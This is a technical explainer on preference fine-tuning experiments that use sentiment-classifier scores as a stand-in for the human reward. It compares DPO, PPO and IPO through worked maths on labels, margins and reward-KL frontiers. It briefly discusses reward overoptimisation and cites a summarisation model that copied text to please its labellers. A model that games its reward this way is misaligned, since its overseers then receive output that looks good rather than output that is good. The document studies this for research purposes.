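# Classifier scores as a substitute for the true reward in preference fine-tuning experiments

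## What preference fine-tuning optimises, and why its true reward is missing

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses instead of correct answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, a training algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of response that people picked. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside two other kinds of late training: instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning covers what these two don't, largely matters of style and quality that nobody can write down as a rule. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made the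 release of ChatGPT a success.

Preference fine-tuning assumes that people's choices reflect an underlying quality, called the reward, and every method tries to increase it. Nobody can measure this reward directly in people, so it is hard to tell how well a method has worked. Researchers have therefore run controlled experiments in which a trained classifier, usually one that scores how positive a movie review is, takes the place of people.

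### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. The model is therefore a policy, written pi(y|x), which fine-tuning changes. The reference model, pi_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning started, and has usually already been through supervised training on example responses.

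The data are preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset of human ratings. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a current source. The label records only which response won, so we can't tell from this pair whether the rater cared about the name or the recommendation.

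Comparisons carry less information than scores, but people give them more reliably. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings, and that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings on synthetic tasks.

To get from choices back to a reward, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

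P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigmoid( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's absolute level, no matter how many are collected.

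### The objective

A policy that maximised reward alone would have no reason to stay close to ordinary language. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − beta × KL( pi ‖ pi_ref )

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

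The divergence is large when the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one flat and one cheerful. If the reference model gives each 50% of the time and fine-tuning moves the policy to 10% flat and 90% cheerful, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the cheerful response, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. But if the reference model gave the cheerful response only 1% of the time, a policy that gave each response equally often would have a divergence of about 1.6 nats.

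If the cheerful response has reward 1, the flat one has reward 0, and beta is 0.5, the unchanged reference model scores 0.50 on the objective. The always-cheerful policy scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.65, and the 90% policy scores 0.72. The best policy gives about 88% cheerful responses. With beta at 2, that share falls to about 62%. Beta sets how heavily drift counts against reward, so the best policy is defined only once someone has chosen beta.

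Ziegler and colleagues mention that the penalty keeps the policy's output varied and within the range where a reward model's scores are still valid. In their writing-style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, because they asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Three ways of pursuing it

The older method has two steps. The first is to fit a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, by minimising −log sigmoid( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the preference pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for years usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), draws responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and makes the better-scoring responses more probable.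 PPO also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities so that each update keeps the policy close to a recent snapshot of itself. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty, and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes them in its notation by giving the penalty coefficient its own symbol.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the best policy for the objective is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/beta). Turned round, that relation gives the reward as beta × log( pi / pi_ref ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

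DPO loss = −log sigmoid( beta × [ log( pi(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( pi(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. The size of the shift needed for a given preference probability depends on beta. At beta = 0.1, a 73% preference requires shifting the relative odds of the two responses by 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

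In theory, DPO and the two-step route have the same optimum. In practice, this depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on models flexible enough to represent the reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines the conditional nature of this match. Liu and colleagues judge that the better choice depends on the data and on how badly the assumptions fail.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. It draws N responses from the starting model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It is a strong baseline because it involves no reinforcement learning, which can go wrong. However, Rafailov and colleagues note that it is impractical for everyday use, since every query requires generating N responses.

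### Why the result is hard to judge

Researchers who have the policy and the reference model can estimate one term of the objective, the KL divergence between the two. They cannot compute the reward term directly when the labels come from people, because, as Ziegler and colleagues say, one can learn about such a reward only by asking people. When a fine-tuned model disappoints, they therefore do not know whether the labels were noisy, the reward model was poor, or the optimiser stopped short of what the reward model allowed.

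The labels are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. The basic Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share one reward function. Liu and colleagues point out that if they don't, somebody must first decide whether to estimate an average reward, a subgroup's reward or a personal one. The true reward is unobserved, and if raters' tastes differ, a single one may not exist.

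More labels would reduce the noise but would not fix the reward model. It is trained on the starting model's responses, then used to score a policy that writes differently. If the reward model cannot represent the human reward exactly, training finds the best fit to the starting model's responses, which may not be the best fit to the policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that even unlimited labels and unlimited reinforcement learning may fail to reach the best policy.

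*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds how far a policy can fall short of the best policy. If the policy is flexible enough to follow its reward model, the shortfall is at most the reward model's largest error in estimating the difference in reward between two responses. Measuring that error requires the true reward, so people who have only human labels cannot calculate the bound for their own model.

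Researchers can instead measure a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. Rafailov and colleagues did this for summaries and dialogue, with the language model GPT-4 as judge, because they said the true reward is unknown in the real world. On Reddit summaries, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written references, and PPO won 57% at its best setting. These percentages compare two complete pipelines, so we can't tell from them whether PPO lost the four points to its reward model or to its own optimisation.

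The choice of judge and prompt also adds uncertainty. When DPO and PPO summaries were compared directly, DPO's win rate was 47% with GPT-4 judging under a simple prompt, 54% when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 58% with human raters.

In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a model trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 30,000 in 62% of comparisons on news articles, but in only 40% on Reddit posts. Training runs varied a good deal and they suspected noise, but repeating the runs with human raters was expensive. The 60,000-label model also beat the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time, though it copied whole sentences from the post in 71% of cases. The labellers had probably been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Because the same pool of labellers supplied the training labels and judged the results, the high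 win rate showed that the model had learned to please them. The paper calls such evaluation "perilous".

### Declaring a reward

An experimenter can get around the missing true reward by defining it as the score of a trained classifier. The classifier then labels the training data by comparing pairs of responses. The higher-scoring response is either always labelled the winner or labelled the winner with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The method under test receives only these labels, just as it would receive only people's choices. After training, the experimenter scores the policy's responses with the same classifier.

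With a classifier's score as the true reward, an experimenter can test separately whether the labels, the reward model or the optimiser caused a poor result. The experimenter controls how noisy the labels are, and can check a reward model against the function it was meant to learn. The experimenter can also have PPO optimise the classifier's score directly, without a reward model, so that any remaining shortfall is due to the optimiser.

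Human labels are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) said they used a synthetic set-up because human labels are expensive, and fitting curves takes many measurements.

Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews as a "mock" labeller in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues popularised the movie-review version, which is still in use. Four papers take their reward from the same freely available sentiment classifier, SiEBERT: *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) and *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026).

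### Two meanings of "proxy"

The vocabulary in this literature is inconsistent, and "proxy" is the worst case. Sometimes the word means a stand-in for people. Rafailov and colleagues call GPT-4 a proxy for human evaluation, and a sentiment classifier that replaces human labellers is a proxy in the same sense. Gao and colleagues use the word for a reward model trained on labels, as a stand-in for whatever produced those labels. In their synthetic set-up, a large "gold" reward model produces the labels and the proxies are trained on them. A classifier can therefore be a proxy for people while a second model, trained on the classifier's labels, is a proxy for the classifier.

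*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) has both links in one chain. Readers' votes on Reddit stories train a gold evaluator, the gold evaluator relabels pairs of stories, and smaller proxy judges learn from the new labels. "Ground truth" is no safer, since Rafailov and colleagues apply it both to the unknown human reward and to their sentiment classifier. The terms used from here on are these:

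| Term | What it is | Who can read its value | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | The function assumed to lie behind people's preferences | Nobody | Latent reward, human reward, ground truth |
| Synthetic reward | A classifier or model score that the experiment declares to be the reward | The experimenter, for any response | Mock reward, oracle, gold reward, ground truth |
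| Learned proxy | A reward model trained on preference labels that the synthetic reward produced | The experimenter and the training algorithm | Proxy reward model |

Researchers can measure the gap between the synthetic reward and the learned proxy, and this gap can widen during training. If a policy is optimised strongly enough for the proxy, its proxy score may rise while its synthetic reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. But the gap between the synthetic reward and the true reward remains unknown.

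DPO fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it trains no separate reward model. Its counterpart to the learned proxy is the implicit reward, beta × log(pi / pi_ref), which is computed from the policy and the reference policy. An experimenter can still compare the implicit reward with the classifier's score, but an error in it is an error in both the reward estimate and the policy, so the two can't be separated as they can with PPO.

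## Turning classifier scores into preference labels

A classifier scores one text at a time, so an experimenter has to turn its scores into choices between two texts for preference fine-tuning. The experimenter first picks or trains a classifier and fine-tunes a language model on suitable text to serve as the reference model. They then sample several responses to each prompt, score them, pair them up and mark a winner in each pair. Most of this is routine, but the experimenter must also decide which form of the score counts as the reward and whether the higher score always wins, and these two decisions affect everything trained on the labels.

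### The mock labeller

Ziegler and colleagues trained their product-review classifier themselves. It was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 6 layers. Its training data were Amazon reviews, sorted into positive and negative, with equal numbers of each. Such a classifier outputs a probability p that a review is positive. The experimenters took their reward from one step earlier in the calculation, the number that goes into the final sigmoid. That number is the log odds:

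log odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log odds of 0, 0.88 to 2, and 0.27 to −1. Log odds have no upper or lower limit.

The classifier was built for product reviews, but the experiments used it to score fiction. The policy started from a language model fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more, and the classifier scored the excerpt and continuation together. The mismatch was acceptable because the experimenters wanted a known function with some of the complexity of human judgement, not an accurate measure of sentiment in novels.

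The simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest log odds out of four. Human labellers in the same paper also saw four, because once a person has read the excerpt, judging several continuations takes little extra effort. The reward model's loss was a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance of picking a continuation is its exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all four. Each choice shows that the winner beats the other three, but not how those three rank against each other.

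### The movie-review recipe

For their movie-review version, Rafailov and colleagues used IMDb reviews. Their base model was GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. The synthetic reward came from SiEBERT, which is built on the text model RoBERTa. They chose these larger models because the default ones wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

The experiment began by fine-tuning GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews so that its continuations would read like reviews. The paper's main text reports training until convergence, while its appendix reports one pass over a subset of the data. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between them, and the choice matters because this model generates all the responses in the preference data and is also the reference model for measuring KL divergence.

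The prompts were the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, short enough to leave the sentiment largely open. The fine-tuned model wrote 4 completions for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave the classifier 100,000 texts to score. Four completions form 6 pairs, so the dataset had 150,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the completion to which the classifier gave the higher probability of being positive was the preferred one.

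Those 150,000 labels contain less information than 150,000 independent comparisons would. The higher score always wins, so a single ranking of a prefix's 4 completions determines all 6 of its labels. Each completion appears in three pairs, so the policy sees only 100,000 different texts. It would have seen 300,000 if each pair had been drawn separately.

DPO trained on these pairs directly. For PPO, the experimenters first trained a learned proxy on the pairs, starting again from GPT-2-large. They made three passes over the data and kept the version that most often picked the right winner on held-out pairs. The learned proxy and the synthetic reward therefore differed in both architecture and training.

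Later papers that say they follow this recipe often change it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) used a smaller classifier trained on IMDb, sampled two responses per prompt and left out ties, with datasets of 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) kept SiEBERT but also sampled two completions per prefix. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) used a classifier built for Twitter posts and started from Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model, which was fine-tuned on positive reviews only and then prompted with negative ones. Rewards from two papers are therefore on a common scale only if the classifier, the form of the score and the reference model all match.

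### Forms of the score

Suppose a prefix has two completions, a warm one with log odds of 2 and a cool one with log odds of −1. If the experimenter uses the log odds as the reward, the difference is 3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the warm completion a 95% chance of winning. The same completions have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27, so if the experimenter uses the probability as the reward instead, the difference is only 0.61 and the warm completion's chance of winning falls to 65%. With labels drawn at random according to these chances, the cool completion would win about one time in twenty using log odds and more than one time in three using probabilities.

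Using log odds makes the 95% easy to interpret. Suppose each review were independently positive with the probability that the classifier gives it. If exactly one of the two reviews were positive, there would be a 95% chance that it was the warm one.

Two other forms appear in the literature. Rho and Lee rescale the probability to run from −1 to 1, using 2(p − 0.5). Amini and colleagues use 1 minus the probability of "negative" if the classifier calls a review negative, and 1 plus the probability of "positive" if it calls the review positive. Unlike Rho and Lee's score, this one is never negative. Reviews classified as negative score between 0 and 0.5, and those classified as positive score between 1.5 and 2, so the score jumps by 1 where the classification changes.

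| Form of the score | Range | The two completions | Difference | Chance that the warm one wins | Highest chance possible for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | No limits | 2 and −1 | 3 | 95% | Approaches 100% |
| Probability p | 0 to 1 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 0.61 | 65% | 73% |
| 2(p − 0.5), from Rho and Lee | −1 to 1 | 0.76 and −0.46 | 1.22 | 77% | 88% |
| Two-band score, from Amini and colleagues | 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2 | 1.88 and 0.27 | 1.61 | 83% | 88% |

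The last two columns assume that the experimenter samples labels from the Bradley-Terry formula. Amini and colleagues do not, so their row is included only for comparison. On the plain probability scale, the most positive review possible would lose to the most negative one 27% of the time.

The output of sentiment classifiers is also easy to misread in code, because many return the predicted class and the confidence in that class. Christopoulou and colleagues define their score as the probability of "positive" for a review classified as positive, and 1 minus that probability for one classified as negative. Read literally, this definition gives a score of 0.9 to a review with a 10% chance of being positive. For the negative case, they presumably mean 1 minus the confidence in "negative", which equals the probability of "positive".

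### Saturation

Scores built on probabilities flatten out at both ends, which is called saturation. Suppose two reviews have log odds of 4 and 8, which correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997. The second review should win 98% of the time if the scores are log odds, because it leads by 4, but only 50.4% of the time if they are probabilities, because it leads by 0.018. The slope of the probability with respect to the log odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at log odds of 0, 0.018 at 4, and 0.0003 at 8.

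Saturation also changes which policy is best. The best policy reweights the reference model by exp(reward/beta), so a reward between 0 and 1 can raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of at most exp(1/beta), which is about 22,000 if beta is 0.1 but only 2.7 if beta is 1. Log odds have no such cap. If beta is 1, the best policy raises the odds of the warm completion over the cool one by a factor of 20 when the reward is the log odds, and 1.8 when it is the probability.

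Whether log odds or probability makes the better reward depends on the experiment. If the reward is the log odds, a policy can keep increasing it by writing more and more gushing reviews, including ones far more extreme than any in the classifier's training data. If the reward is the probability, the policy gains almost nothing once the probability is close to 1. But differences in log odds then become very small differences in probability, and rounding can erase them. In 16-bit half precision, a common number format for neural networks, a probability rounds to exactly 1 at log odds of about 8.3, so two reviews above that point tie.

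### Shifts and changes of scale

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same too. Adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x)/beta), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

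This matters in practice because the classifier usually scores the prompt together with the response. Suppose a gloomy opening lowers the log odds of both completions by 4, from 2 and −1 to −2 and −5. If the reward is the log odds, the difference is still 3, and the warm completion is still preferred 95% of the time. But if the reward is the probability, the rewards are now 0.119 and 0.007, and the warm completion's chance of being preferred falls from 65% to 53%. A shift leaves the preference unchanged only if it adds the same amount to both completions on the scale the experimenter chose as the reward. Real classifiers do not just add the effects of prompt and response, so even on the log-odds scale the prompt's effect cancels only approximately.

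Adding a constant to every score can also change the labels if the responses are compared with something outside the pair. Rho and Lee's simulated labeller can reject both responses, an option with a fixed score of 0. Subtracting 0.5 from the classifier's probability therefore sets the line between acceptable and unacceptable at a 50% chance of "positive".

Changing the scale has larger effects. Doubling the log odds of the two completions raises the difference between them to 6, so the warm one wins 99.8% of the time. Halving them gives a difference of 1.5 and a win rate of 82%. Rescaling also changes the best policy unless beta is multiplied by the same factor.

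*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the relation between label noise, the KL penalty and beta. Suppose that a labeller prefers y1 with probability sigmoid( (r1 − r2)/s ), where a larger s means noisier choices, and that the objective penalizes KL divergence by lambda per nat. The matching value of beta in the DPO loss is then lambda/s. An experimenter who finds the 65% labels too noisy might divide every difference in probability by 0.2 before applying the sigmoid, so that the warm completion wins 96% of the time. If lambda is 0.1, DPO then needs a beta of 0.5 to aim for the same policy as before. Leaving beta at 0.1 would make the target shift in log odds five times as large as the one that maximizes the objective.

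### Always the higher score, or a weighted coin

Preference labels can be deterministic, always favouring the response with the higher score, or sampled with the Bradley-Terry probability. Most of these experiments use deterministic labels, including those by Ziegler, Rafailov, Gao, Amini, Christopoulou and their colleagues. Gao and colleagues tried sampling but dropped it because the results were noisier.

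Rho and Lee do sample the label. They add random noise to the scores of both responses and to the reject option's score of 0, and record whichever total is highest. They use Gumbel noise because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables falls below any value z with probability sigmoid(z). Comparing two noisy scores is therefore the same as drawing the winner from the Bradley-Terry formula. With the reject option included, the probabilities follow the same exponential formula as in Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choice. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is large relative to scores that span only 2. Even if both responses get the maximum positive score, the simulated labeller rejects both about 16% of the time.

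Deterministic labels have two advantages. They always agree with the synthetic reward, so a method needs fewer of them to learn the order of responses. Apart from rounding, they also don't depend on the form of the score, because log odds, probabilities and the two-band score all put reviews in the same order.

The labels, however, don't record how far apart the two scores are. A review with a probability of 0.9991 is preferred to one with 0.9990 just as it is to one with 0.01. Such close pairs may be common. If half of the reference model's reviews are clearly positive and half clearly negative, about half of all randomly drawn pairs contain two reviews of the same kind, and their labels depend on differences that no reader would notice.

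Deterministic labels therefore cannot identify the best policy. Using log odds as the reward gives a different best policy from using probabilities, as the factors of 20 and 1.8 showed, but both rewards produce the same dataset. Adding more pairs would not help a method choose between the two policies.

Amini and colleagues keep the deterministic labels but use the score difference, which those labels omit, in the loss. They subtract an offset of log d from the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. At the start of training, this gives a pair a weight of d/(1 + d) in the update, so pairs with almost equal scores have little effect, whereas plain DPO gives every pair a weight of one half. Because of the jump in their two-band score, d is above 1 whenever the classifier puts the two reviews in different classes and below 0.5 whenever it puts them in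 the same class. The offset is therefore positive for the first group and negative for the second, so the method depends partly on the classification threshold. They also tried the plain difference as an offset, but the policy moved further from the reference model for the same reward.

### Why margins grow without limit

Deterministic labels also conflict with DPO's Bradley-Terry assumption, under which any finite difference in reward leaves the worse response some chance of winning. If one response always wins, only an infinite difference in reward fits.

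In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects the policy. They considered two responses, one of which people always prefer. If the reward difference is infinite, the formula for the best policy gives the other response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. The formula divides the reward difference by beta, the strength of the penalty, and infinity divided by any finite number is still infinity. The penalty restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to certainty.

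The DPO loss shows how this happens during training. Call the bracket in the loss the margin: the log of how much fine-tuning has raised the odds of the winner over the loser. The loss on one pair keeps falling as the margin grows. The size of its gradient is

beta × sigmoid( −beta × margin )

With a beta of 0.1, this is 0.05 at the start of training, about 0.005 at a margin of 30 nats, and 0.000005 at 100 nats. It shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss.

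With sampled labels, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin. If the warm completion wins 95% of the time, that minimum is where sigmoid(0.1 × margin) equals 0.95, at a margin of about 30 nats. Above that, the gradient from the 5% of labels that favour the cool completion outweighs the gradient from the rest, so training reduces the margin. The synthetic reward implies the same margin, since a difference of 3 in log odds divided by a beta of 0.1 is 30.

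That calculation assumes many labels for the same pair, but a typical dataset has only one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a response with a true win rate of 80% can easily win every comparison in a small sample. With three labels, this happens about half the time. If a model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, a single sampled label pushes the margin as far as a deterministic one would, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Sampling limits the margins only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike, so that conflicting labels on different pairs can balance out.

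In practice, training stops long before the margins become infinite. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops affecting training once its gradient falls below some threshold. The threshold stands for noise in the updates, a declining learning rate and the limited length of training. The final margin is then (1/beta) × log(beta/threshold − 1). In experiments on a general preference dataset with a 4-billion-parameter model and plain gradient descent, the best-fitting threshold was about 0.0006. The formula then gives a margin of about 50 nats at a beta of 0.1, about 275 nats at 0.01 and no movement at all below 0.0012. The measured margins had the same general shape, peaking at a small beta and declining on either side. None of these quantities involves the size of the difference in reward, so if the labels are deterministic, how far a DPO policy moves depends heavily on the optimiser's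 settings.

Other losses limit the margin directly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which directly maximises the probability of winning. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty remains effective even when one response always wins. In Kruzhilov's notation, the IPO loss is the squared difference between the margin and 1/(2 × beta), so a beta of 0.1 gives every pair a target of 5 nats, and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. A conservative version of DPO assumes that a fixed share of labels are wrong, which also makes the best margin finite. Each method uses one target for all pairs, so neither recovers the distances lost by using deterministic labels.

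Limiting the margin also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If both responses become a thousand times less probable, the ratio and the loss stay the same, even though the policy has moved far from the reference model.

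### Why Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies

The two-step method has the same infinite target, since a reward model trained on deterministic labels can always lower its loss by spreading its scores further apart. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice because regularisation keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection. Comparing PPO and DPO on deterministic labels therefore partly measures how early each method stops fitting them.

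Finite scores can still have the wrong scale. To correct this, Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned proxy so that its scores on the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With this scaling, a beta of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward for each nat of KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues had a harder problem, because they wanted to plot proxy scores and gold scores together. They labelled 100,000 pairs with their gold reward model, held back 10% for validation, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A pair in which the gold model gave one response a 60% chance of winning got the same label as a pair in which it gave 99%, so the proxies could not learn the gold model's confidence from the labels. The gaps between a proxy's scores would instead reflect how reliably it could predict which response had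 the higher gold score. A large proxy that made few mistakes would spread its scores further apart than a small one, and on the plot this difference in units would look like a difference in reward.

They corrected this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a single number, chosen so that the scaled scores best predicted the soft labels on the validation pairs. These soft labels were the gold model's probabilities instead of plain wins and losses. They also shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

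Both corrections came after the experiments. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response whatever the scale of the scores, so the scale could not have affected its results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues thought the scale was unlikely to matter because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts its steps to the scale of the loss. That argument is strongest without a KL penalty, which they left out of most of their runs. With a penalty, doubling the proxy's scores has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient, beta.

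## Comparing methods by reward and KL divergence

An experimenter who knows the reward can score every policy with it, but a higher average score does not necessarily mean a better method. Nearly any method scores higher if the experimenter lets the policy drift further from the reference model, for example by lowering beta. Rafailov and colleagues therefore argue that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL divergence.

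Researchers compare methods by their reward-KL frontiers. A method's frontier is the highest reward it reaches at each level of KL divergence, whatever settings produced it. Comparing methods at the same beta would be unfair because beta alone does not determine the final KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. With DPO on deterministic labels, the final KL divergence also depends heavily on the optimiser's settings.

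### Drawing a frontier

The experimenter trains each method several times, changing how far the policy may drift each time. This means changing beta for DPO, while for PPO it can also mean setting a target KL divergence and adjusting beta during training to hit it. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used takes the relative error, (KL − target) / target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies beta by 1 plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so beta rises by 2%. At that rate beta doubles after 35 updates.

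Checkpoints saved during training add more points, because a partly trained policy also has a reward and a KL divergence. For each checkpoint, the experimenter samples responses to held-out prompts, averages their classifier scores and estimates the KL divergence. One policy dominates another if it has a higher reward at the same or lower KL, or the same reward at a lower KL. The frontier consists of the policies that no other policy from the same method dominates. If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that method earns a higher reward at every KL divergence. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much KL divergence is acceptable.

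The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the average of log( pi / pi_ref ) over sampled responses. The log ratio of a single response can be negative, even though the divergence can't be, so the estimate needs many samples. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, sampled four completions for each of 512 movie-review prefixes. Rafailov and colleagues instead report the sum of the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at each step. If the responses are sampled from the policy, both calculations give the same number on average. The second is usually less noisy because it accounts for every possible next token, not just the sampled one.

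### The best possible frontier

With a known reward, one can also work out the best that any method could do. For a given prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − beta × log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. The reward can be written as beta × log( exp(r/beta) ), which puts everything inside one logarithm:

objective = −beta × average of log( pi(y|x) / [ pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) ] )

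The expression in square brackets is almost a policy, but its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

pi\*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

Substituting pi\* into the objective leaves two terms:

objective = beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL( pi ‖ pi\* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So pi\* is the best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly beta times its KL divergence from pi\*.

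Suppose a prompt has four possible responses and beta is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.544 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 20.09 | 2.009 | 0.69 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 2.906. The reference model has a mean reward of −0.30. The optimal policy has a mean reward of 2.22 and a KL divergence of 1.16 nats, and its objective is log Z, or about 1.07. A policy that always gave response D would have a reward of 3, but its KL divergence would be log(10), or 2.30 nats, so its objective would be only 0.70.

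Repeating the calculation for other values of beta traces out the best possible frontier:

| Beta | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 2.07 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

No policy can lie above this curve. A policy with a KL divergence of 1.16 nats and a mean reward above 2.22 would have a higher objective than the optimal policy at a beta of 1, which is impossible. The curve also gets flatter as the KL divergence grows. The first 0.36 nats raise the reward by 1.43, while the last 0.23 nats raise it by only 0.09. The slope at each point equals beta, so the optimal policy for a given beta is at the point beyond which more KL divergence would add less than beta to the reward per nat.

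### Estimating the optimum from samples

A language model has too many possible responses to compute Z(x) by summing over them, so Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling. For a given prompt, they drew many continuations from the reference model, scored them and weighted each one by exp(r/beta). The weighted average of the scores estimates the optimal policy's mean reward.

The same samples also give the KL divergence of pi\*. The plain average of the weights estimates Z, and the formula for pi\* implies that the KL divergence is the mean reward divided by beta, minus log Z. In the four-response example, that is 2.223 − 1.067 = 1.156 nats. The experimenter can therefore calculate the whole curve by varying beta, without training a model or drawing new samples.

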